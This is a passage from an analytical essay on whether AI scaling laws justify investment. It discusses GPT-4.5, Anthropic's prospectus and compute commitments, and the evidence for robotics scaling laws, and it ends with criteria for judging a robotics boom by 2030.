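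These statements are good evidence that OpenAI used scaling laws to help explain its spending, but weaker evidence that the laws changed its decisions, because Altman had an interest in persuading investors that more money would bring more progress. The claim about arbitrary amounts also goes beyond any measured law, and Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that their own curves must eventually break down.

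Anthropic is a useful case because its own staff made the 2022 argument about risk. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the filing, reports that Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gives $637 billion. The lower figure probably leaves out leases of Google's chips through Broadcom, which Parekh lists at $161 billion, almost exactly the difference between the two totals.

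The size of Anthropic's commitments doesn't show how much of the spending depends on a scaling law. A company that believed in predictable returns from scale might well sign such contracts, but Anthropic would also need many computers to serve its customers even if it never trained a larger model.

Investors had other evidence by this time. Tomasz Tunguz of the venture firm Theory Ventures, whom Fried quotes, based the case for a very high valuation on Anthropic's rapid growth, high margin and operating profit. The case against was the company's computing commitments, contracts that cannot be cancelled, and customers who may leave. Neither case depends on forecasting a model's loss. Scaling laws are probably most persuasive before a company has much revenue, when investors have little else to extrapolate. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026,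 Parekh reports.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 succeeded technically but had a short life as a product. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest chat model at the time. The company's researchers later said that they had prepared for the training run with large trial runs, and that the model's loss had continued to follow the scaling laws. GPT-4.5 scored 37 per cent on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o.

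But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model from the same company, scored 87 per cent on that exam. Through the API, GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 15 times as much per output token. In April, less than seven weeks after the release, OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July. It recommended GPT-4.1, which performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower price.

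A defender of the risk argument can fairly reply that the forecast was correct. OpenAI wanted to know whether a larger run would lower the loss, and it did. The problem was that another training method had become a better way to give models some of the most valuable abilities, and smaller models had become good enough for many customers. In the invented example, GPT-4.5 would be one of the 18 projects that pass the technical test but attract too little demand.

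The reply upholds the forecast but makes it less useful to investors. They cannot use a scaling law for one method to predict that a cheaper method is about to overtake it, as diffusion models overtook autoregressive models in image generation. OpenAI has not published what GPT-4.5 cost or earned, so outsiders cannot tell whether the project lost money. The project may also have helped OpenAI train later models.

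### Rivals on the same curve

A published scaling law lowers the risk for everyone who reads it. If several companies can predict that a larger model will be better, several may build one, and competition will push down the price. In the invented example where demand is certain, if competition halves the return from $300 million to $150 million, the expected gain falls from $64 million to $10 million. Rivals can arrive quickly, as the many models that followed GPT-3 show.

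Companies can protect themselves by keeping their best training methods secret or by staying ahead. Staying ahead is expensive. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, notes that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models at most six months old. A new model can bring in a lot of money, but its developer may have only a short time to recover the cost before customers move to a newer one, often from the same company.

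Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Growth of 45 per cent in a quarter is still high by most companies' standards, and Mowshowitz expects it to pick up again. But revenue depended on how Anthropic's models compared with a rival's, and a company cannot calculate that from its own scaling law.

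### Larger and more correlated bets

Safer runs may encourage companies to take bigger risks. In the first version of the invented example, the company had a 60 per cent chance of losing $100 million, an average loss of $60 million. If the company runs pilots and demand is certain, the chance of loss falls to 6 per cent. The company could then spend $1 billion on a run and face the same average loss as before, but a failure would cost ten times as much.

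This may be reasonable, since a larger run may also earn more. But the forecast could be wrong in a way that the pilot runs can't reveal, for example if the curve bends beyond the measured range. Increasing the budget gradually limits this risk, because each run tests the curve a little further before the next one.

Bets by different companies can also fail together. Suppose ten companies each face the 24 per cent chance of loss from the example with uncertain demand. If their projects were independent, the chance that all ten lost money would be less than one in a million. If they all relied on the same curve and the same customers, that chance could be as high as 24 per cent.

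Real AI companies are closely connected in this way. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, suppliers and competitors. A fall in demand for AI would hurt them in several ways at once. Some commitments are flexible. For example, either side can cancel Anthropic's SpaceX contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. But many others require minimum payments even if the company does not use the computers.

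### Shrinking returns and limited data

Altman's logarithmic relation and the power laws for loss both imply that steady progress costs more and more money. If each step costs ten times as much as the last, it must also be worth ten times as much for the return on each dollar to stay the same.

Altman answers that the value of intelligence rises even faster than that, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He could be right, since a model that can finish a day's work unaided may be worth far more than one that almost can. But this is a judgement about the economy, and scaling laws for loss provide no evidence for it.

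Altman also observed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Falling costs help a developer sell more, but they also let rivals offer last year's abilities for a tenth of last year's price. *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* (梁, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, but usage grew enough that total revenue did not fall.

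Training data may become scarce before money does. Ganguli and colleagues compare model size, data and training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, in which a shortage of one limits the gain from the others. If the best amount of data grows as the square root of compute, a run with 1,000 times the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model would need about 520 trillion tokens. By comparison, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human-written text was roughly 300 trillion tokens.

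Developers who run short of fresh human text can reuse text, generate new text with other models, or train on problems whose answers a program can check. These methods may work very well, but a law fitted to fresh human text does not show how well. A law with a separate data term does show how much a shortage would raise the loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, training on 15 trillion tokens instead of unlimited data raises the loss by only about 0.03 nats at any model size. Whether that matters depends on what the lower loss would be worth.

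### The argument over AI spending in late 2026

Some sceptics think investors trust scaling laws too much. Simon White, a strategist at Bloomberg, argued in a September 2026 column, reported by 李 in *数万亿美元AI投资押注了什么*, that AI investment rests on three assumptions: people will use ever more tokens, scaling laws will keep working, and AI will be able to do ever more tasks. If models stopped improving with scale, White expects demand for training compute, which accounts for 20 to 40 per cent of token use, to fall first. Laboratories would then mainly sell the use of existing models, and White doubts that this business could justify their valuations.

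White also sees signs that models are improving more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the rapid rise in scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier. But much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and other methods, so that progress does not prove the original scaling laws will continue to hold. The concern about demand is stronger, since better models do not guarantee enough paying customers.

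Another objection is that the cost per unit of AI output may rise as AI companies grow. Guest columnist Jason Bloomberg predicts this in SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), arguing that AI will not enjoy the economies of scale that made cloud computing profitable. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, and cloud companies reduced their unit costs by buying huge numbers of cheap servers.

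Anthropic has so far grown rapidly while its computing costs have fallen relative to its revenue. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. These figures are only partial evidence against Bloomberg's argument, because they compare costs with revenue instead of output, and the ratio could worsen if competition forced prices down.

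Optimists also point to how little most customers spend. Half of the Fortune 500 each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but according to Fried, Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. The analyst Ben Bajarin takes this as a sign that the market is at an early stage. Spending has room to grow, but it could also be low because many companies have not yet found much use for the models.

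OpenAI's finances look worse, although the available figures are older. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion. Both companies had researchers with long experience of scaling laws, so the difference in their results probably owes more to products, prices and customers than to how well they could forecast a model's loss.

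Anthropic needs to keep growing to meet these commitments. The payments are spread over several years, but $800 billion equals about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace of $16.8 billion a quarter. Azhar thinks Anthropic can become reliably profitable, but considers it an open question whether it can grow fast enough to pay for the computing it has promised to buy.

The same uncertainty affects anyone buying the shares. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), another article in the series, estimates the return on shares bought at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming that after next year revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, which would continue the recent slowdown, the buyer earns 2.2 to 4.5 per cent a year, less than the roughly 5 per cent on US government bonds. If it is $193 billion, the buyer earns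 11.4 to 13.9 per cent a year.

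## Robotics: a forecast still being tested

Researchers have published scaling laws for robots since 2024, but it is unclear whether a boom will follow. The earliest studies measured how often a robot succeeds at a task. Later ones mostly measured how well a model predicts the next movement, which is easier to test but further from what a customer would pay for. Success rates and investment both rose quickly in 2026, but use outside trials seems to have stayed small.

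### Laws for task success

Sartor and Thompson did not train any robots themselves. They searched 327 papers for experiments in which researchers had varied the data, model size or compute and reported how often the robot succeeded. Only 13 per cent of the papers contained such an experiment, but many of those contained several, and 214 experiments had enough data points to fit a curve. The study first appeared in May 2024, though the version with 327 papers counts publications up to December of that year. For data, they fitted this formula:

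error rate = (A/D)^α + E

D is the number of demonstrations, E is the floor, and A sets the curve's position. The median exponent for data was 0.217, so halving the error above the floor takes about 24 times as many demonstrations. Increasing only model size, it takes 56 times as many parameters. Increasing only compute, it takes 736 times as much, although all the compute results came from a single paper. Using the average exponents, halving the error takes about 6 times the data for tasks like those in training and nearly 90 times for tasks unlike them.

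These curves are a weak basis for forecasting. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any three points that show diminishing returns, and many of the experiments had no more than three. In the typical data experiment, the largest dataset was only ten times the size of the smallest. Sartor and Thompson also focused on exponents between 0 and 1, which excludes any experiment where more data made the robot worse. They say they were not trying to predict the performance of particular models.

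They also concluded that robots improve faster with scale than language models do. But the language exponents they used come from formulas without a floor on the loss, which makes language look less responsive to scale. Compound's survey concluded the opposite.

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ran their own experiments with real robots. They used imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded demonstrations. People used hand-held grippers to record a task in 32 places, with a different object in each. The researchers trained models on demonstrations from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these places, then tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored the attempts without knowing which model was controlling the robot.

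The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score fell roughly as a power law as the number of place-object pairs grew. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. In one experiment with 16 places and 64 objects, 800 demonstrations worked about as well as 6,400. A company that counts only its hours of data could therefore overestimate how much its robots will improve.

For placing a computer mouse on its pad, Lin and colleagues forecast that a score of 0.99 out of 1 would require 1,191 pairs. They left the forecast for later researchers to test. Their published scores reproduce the figure with this formula, where n is the number of pairs:

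gap = 1.26 × n^−0.68

The fit is poor at both ends. With one pair, it gives a gap of 1.26, although the largest possible gap is 1. With 32 pairs, it gives 0.12, but the measured gap was 0.08. A line through the three largest experiments reaches a score of 0.99 at about 175 pairs. The same data can therefore support two estimates that differ almost sevenfold.

The team's practical advice worked better. For two new tasks, four people spent one afternoon recording 50 demonstrations for each of 32 pairs. In new places, the resulting models succeeded about 88 per cent of the time at folding towels and about 90 per cent at unplugging chargers.

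### Laws for prediction error

Testing on real robots is slow, so other teams have measured how well models predict recorded behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study later presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, relied mainly on 8.6 years of recorded video-game play, but also used 14 days of recordings of people operating a robot arm. Some models predicted the next image, and others predicted the person's next action.

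The loss followed power laws in several of these experiments. When the team trained a picture-predicting model with ten times the compute used for the fit, its best size and amount of data came close to the forecast. But how fast the best model size grew with compute depended on the tokenizer, the program that turns each picture into a list of codes. The best size grew as compute to the power of 0.49 with 256 codes per picture, and to the power of 0.62 with 540. With a hundred times more compute, the best model would therefore be about 10 times larger in the first case and 17 times larger in the second.

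Pearce and colleagues explain that each code is easier to predict when more codes describe the same picture. The effect was even greater for models that predicted actions, where the exponent was 0.32 with 540 codes per picture and 0.66 when the model received each picture as a single item. Part of that difference may come from the fitting method, since another method gave 0.47 instead of 0.66. A robotics company therefore cannot safely copy the best model size from a laboratory that processes pictures differently.

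Generalist AI worked at a much larger scale, collecting 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled in homes, warehouses and workplaces for GEN-0, which it announced in November 2025. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. If this pattern is general, researchers who tested only small models could have wrongly concluded that more data does not help robots.

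Generalist first trained models on different amounts of this general data, a stage called pretraining, and then trained them further on particular tasks. It fitted this law to the results:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next action, D is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and D_c and α are fitted constants. In blind comparisons, success rates on real robots also rose with more pretraining data, but the formula does not predict them. Generalist's chart of model sizes shows compute only relative to the largest model, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how much compute the next improvement would need.

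NVIDIA, the chip company, has reported a law for human video. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, used 20,854 hours of video from cameras worn by people at work and at home. Software estimated the position of each person's hands, and the model learned to predict their movements. The team trained models on about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and fitted a straight line to the error against the logarithm of the hours:

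L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but that cannot be right, because the error would reach zero at about 3,000 hours and be negative at 20,000, which is impossible for an average squared error. If D is in thousands of hours, the formula gives sensible values, with the error falling from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

The fit is very close, but five points over a twentyfold range cannot establish the shape of the curve. A power law through the same two end values differs from NVIDIA's formula by less than 3 per cent within that range, but at a million hours it predicts about two and a half times as much error as the formula does. Zheng and colleagues did not extrapolate beyond their data.

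They also tested the models on a robot with human-like hands, after further training on five tasks such as sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as good evidence that human video can teach robots skilled movements. It leaves open how far the trend extends and whether the method works as well for less human-like hands.

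A separate study supports the direction of NVIDIA's result. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) compared models trained with 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of human video, while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps the same. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase in human video. However, this result does not test NVIDIA's formula, which predicts the error on human video rather than task success.

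The table summarises what each law forecasts. Nobody appears to have independently reproduced the numbers in any of them.

| Study | Quantity forecast | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson | Failure rate | Combines experiments by many teams |
| Lin and colleagues | Gap from a perfect task score | Sartor and Thompson also find power laws, but flatter ones on average |
| Pearce and colleagues | Loss on recorded behaviour | No clear reproduction |
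| GEN-0 | Error in the next action | No clear reproduction |
| EgoScale | Error in hand and wrist movements | Another team found that more human video helps |

### Results in 2026

Generalist released GEN-1 in April 2026, five months after GEN-0. The success rates that USV cited, 99 per cent against 64 for GEN-0, match the averages of three tasks that the company charts in Generalist's *GEN-1*:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
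|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 per cent | 50 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Folding boxes | 13 per cent | 81 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Packing phones | 42 per cent | 62 per cent | 99 per cent |

Each GEN-1 result needed only about an hour of robot data for the task. This is a large improvement, and a failure rate of 1 per cent is low enough for some paid work. But Generalist chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that others it tried did not reach a 99 per cent success rate.

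GEN-1 is also not a clean test of the scaling law. Generalist increased its data from 270,000 hours to more than half a million, but it also used more compute, improved its algorithms and added reinforcement learning. The failure rate fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent. With Sartor and Thompson's average exponent, the extra data alone would have reduced it only to about 30 per cent. Either data helped Generalist far more than the average exponent implies, or most of the gain came from the other changes.

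GEN-1.5 followed in August. Generalist AI tested it on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time without further training. After ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task, it succeeded 83 per cent of the time. These rates are lower than GEN-1's, but GEN-1 had about an hour of data for each task.

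Generalist had been training GEN-1.5 for more than eight months, and the model's error in predicting the next action was still falling. The company changed the model's design and algorithms during that time, so the drop in error reflects better methods as well as scale. An article on the trade site humanoid.guide, *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning*, points out that the announcement included no independent validation. Investors compare GEN-1.5 with GPT-3, which was easier to judge because OpenAI reported its scores on public benchmarks.

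In July 2026, Clark described a laundry-folding robot from another company, the startup Sunday, which reported a success rate of 99.1 per cent across 778 folds and nine types of garment. Sunday first trains a large general model, then improves it with a small amount of its own data. It found that these improvements carried over better to unfamiliar homes when the general model was stronger.

Clark took this as evidence that robotics follows the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. But his forecast for robotics remained conditional. Many earlier robot companies failed, and home robots have succeeded only at narrow jobs such as vacuuming. Sunday planned to put its robots in families' homes that autumn, which would be a harder test than its own demonstrations.

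Robots may also improve without a scaling law for robotics. Clark described a test by Anthropic, his own company, of whether its Claude models could operate a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks by itself, and people working with it took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one of the tasks in under 10 minutes. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills and attributed the gain to more general scaling. If such models come to control many robots, the 2020 scaling laws for language models might deserve as much credit as the GEN-0 scaling laws.

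### Investors and their reasons

Investment in robotics companies rose as these results came out. Generalist AI raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). It raised about $198 million more in August, according to *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese article that cites a US regulatory filing. Genesis AI, a Paris startup, raised $500 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in November (Dina, 2026, *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*).

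At least two investors in Generalist use scaling laws to explain their optimism. One of them, USV, adds in its investment announcement, *Generalist*, that better pretraining is not enough. It considers reliability at speed the key measure of whether customers will pay. USV had already invested in two other robotics companies, Viam and Tutor.

Radical Ventures emphasises that GEN-1.5 was still improving smoothly after eight months, and it expects robot models to follow a similar path to language models. Both firms benefit if other investors agree, because their shares would rise in value. NVIDIA has also invested in Generalist, according to 智东西. NVIDIA published the EgoScale law and sells the chips on which companies train large models, so it has several reasons to promote scaling.

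A published scaling law does not seem to determine what investors will pay for a robotics company. 中财网's *AI机器人黑马Generalist估值飙至30亿 通用模型或引爆行业ChatGP* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, put Generalist's August valuation at $3 billion. It gave $11 billion for Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, and $14 billion for Skild AI. Generalist was working with only a few customers at the time. According to the article, some investors expected a breakthrough like ChatGPT, while others warned that a fully general robot model could take years because training data is limited.

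### Data that people must collect

Robots have no ready-made source of training data comparable to the online text used for language models, as Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) explains. Data is commonly collected through teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot to show it what to do. Sartor and Thompson point out that this produces less than 24 hours of data per robot per day, and that each extra hour of data requires more human time.

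Generalist avoids part of this cost by recording people who wear inexpensive devices while they work, and it pretrained GEN-1 without any robot data. But people still have to make the recordings. Between the announcements of GEN-0 and GEN-1, the dataset grew by at least 230,000 hours, or roughly 10,000 hours a week. With the median exponent from the 327 papers, halving the error rate takes 24 times as much data. At the same pace, growing the dataset from 500,000 hours to 24 times that size would take more than 22 years.

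Data collection could speed up, since recording devices are cheap and companies can pay more people to use them. Developers can also use existing video, as NVIDIA did, although software must first estimate the hand movements in it. The objection to relying on data alone is therefore strong, but it is weaker when more data is combined with better methods.

### Measures that don't match performance

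Forecasting prediction error is useful only if a lower error makes robots more successful, and Lin and colleagues found that it often does not. In one water-pouring experiment, error and task score had an almost perfect inverse correlation (−0.98). In another, the correlation was weaker (−0.73), and the error rose at one point when they added more objects. When they trained the same model in two ways, the method with the lower error (0.0049 against 0.0060) produced the robot with the lower score (0.72 against 0.90).

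Pearce and colleagues argue that such failures come from training repeatedly on small datasets. They re-examined published results for simple video games in which models had enough data to avoid repetition, and found correlations stronger than −0.94 between loss and game score. In NVIDIA's EgoScale, the model's error on human video also closely tracked the real robot's performance. However, a game score is easier to predict than success at handling a slippery bottle, and EgoScale compared only five amounts of data, all with the same training method.

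The results suggest that prediction error is a reasonable guide when a team changes only the amount of data, but a poor one when it changes how the model learns. Generalist AI reports that models with relatively high prediction error can sometimes be a better starting point for reinforcement learning, if they keep a range of plausible actions open. A company that judged its models by prediction error alone might therefore discard the one that would perform best after reinforcement learning.

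### Mistakes that add up

A language model's answer can be useful even if it contains a small mistake, but a robot that drops a glass may be unable to continue. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, a robot with an independent 95 per cent chance of success at each step completes the job 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the job 82 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 98 per cent of the time.

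Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. If a robot grips a bottle slightly too low, it may face a situation missing from its training data. In a talk on AI for robots, Jin (2026) argued that even a slight change can turn a familiar task into an unfamiliar one. Jin answered "Not yet" to a question in the slides about whether large-scale pretraining had reached the necessary threshold.

Under a power law, very high reliability takes an enormous amount of data. Across the experiments that Sartor and Thompson collected, the best success rate averaged 67 per cent, while many industrial and home uses require more than 99 per cent. Going from 67 to 99 per cent means cutting the failure rate to one thirty-third. With their average exponent and no floor on the failure rate, that would take more than 300,000 times as much data.

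GEN-1's results show that this calculation can be too pessimistic, because companies don't have to rely on data alone. A robot that detects its mistakes can recover from them, so the chance of failure doesn't have to grow with every step. Generalist describes GEN-1 putting down a part that had slipped and picking it up again. But most of the tasks with high reported success rates are repetitive jobs in which the robot starts over with each attempt, so they don't show how a robot would cope with an hour of varied housework.

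### What would count for or against the forecast

November 2025 is the most useful date for the robotics scaling law, because GEN-0 covered far more data than earlier studies and Generalist went on to build larger systems. A boom would require steep rises in both success rates and actual use, because investment alone is too loose a criterion.

Playground's tests provide a baseline for ability, measured as the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time. If that share keeps rising by 8 percentage points a year, it will grow from 25 per cent in August 2026 to about 36 per cent at the end of 2027, so a share above 50 per cent would show a clear acceleration. The other thresholds in the table are judgements, but setting them now prevents anyone from choosing easier ones later.

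| By | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Robots in ordinary homes succeed about as often as in company demonstrations | Home trials remain tiny, or success rates fall sharply |
| December 2027 | The best system completes more than half of Playground's tasks at least 80 per cent of the time | The share is 36 per cent or less |
| December 2027 | A team forecasts a larger model's success rate on real robots before training it, and the forecast is accurate | Prediction error keeps falling but success rates do not improve |
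| November 2030 | At least one company earns $1 billion a year from work done by robots with general-purpose models | No company comes close |

The last row uses the five-year deadline suggested earlier. If Sartor and Thompson's study counts as the first law, the deadline moves to May 2029. A slow start in 2027 would weaken the forecast but not refute it, because ChatGPT came almost three years after OpenAI's first scaling law. If use is still small in November 2030, robotics should count as a false alarm, even if a boom begins later.

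Even if a boom comes before the deadline, its starting date would need checking. If sales records show that use began to rise steeply before November 2025, GEN-0's law came too late to forecast the boom. If the successful robots run on models like Claude, which learned mostly from text, the law would have preceded a boom built on a different method, as OpenAI's image law did.
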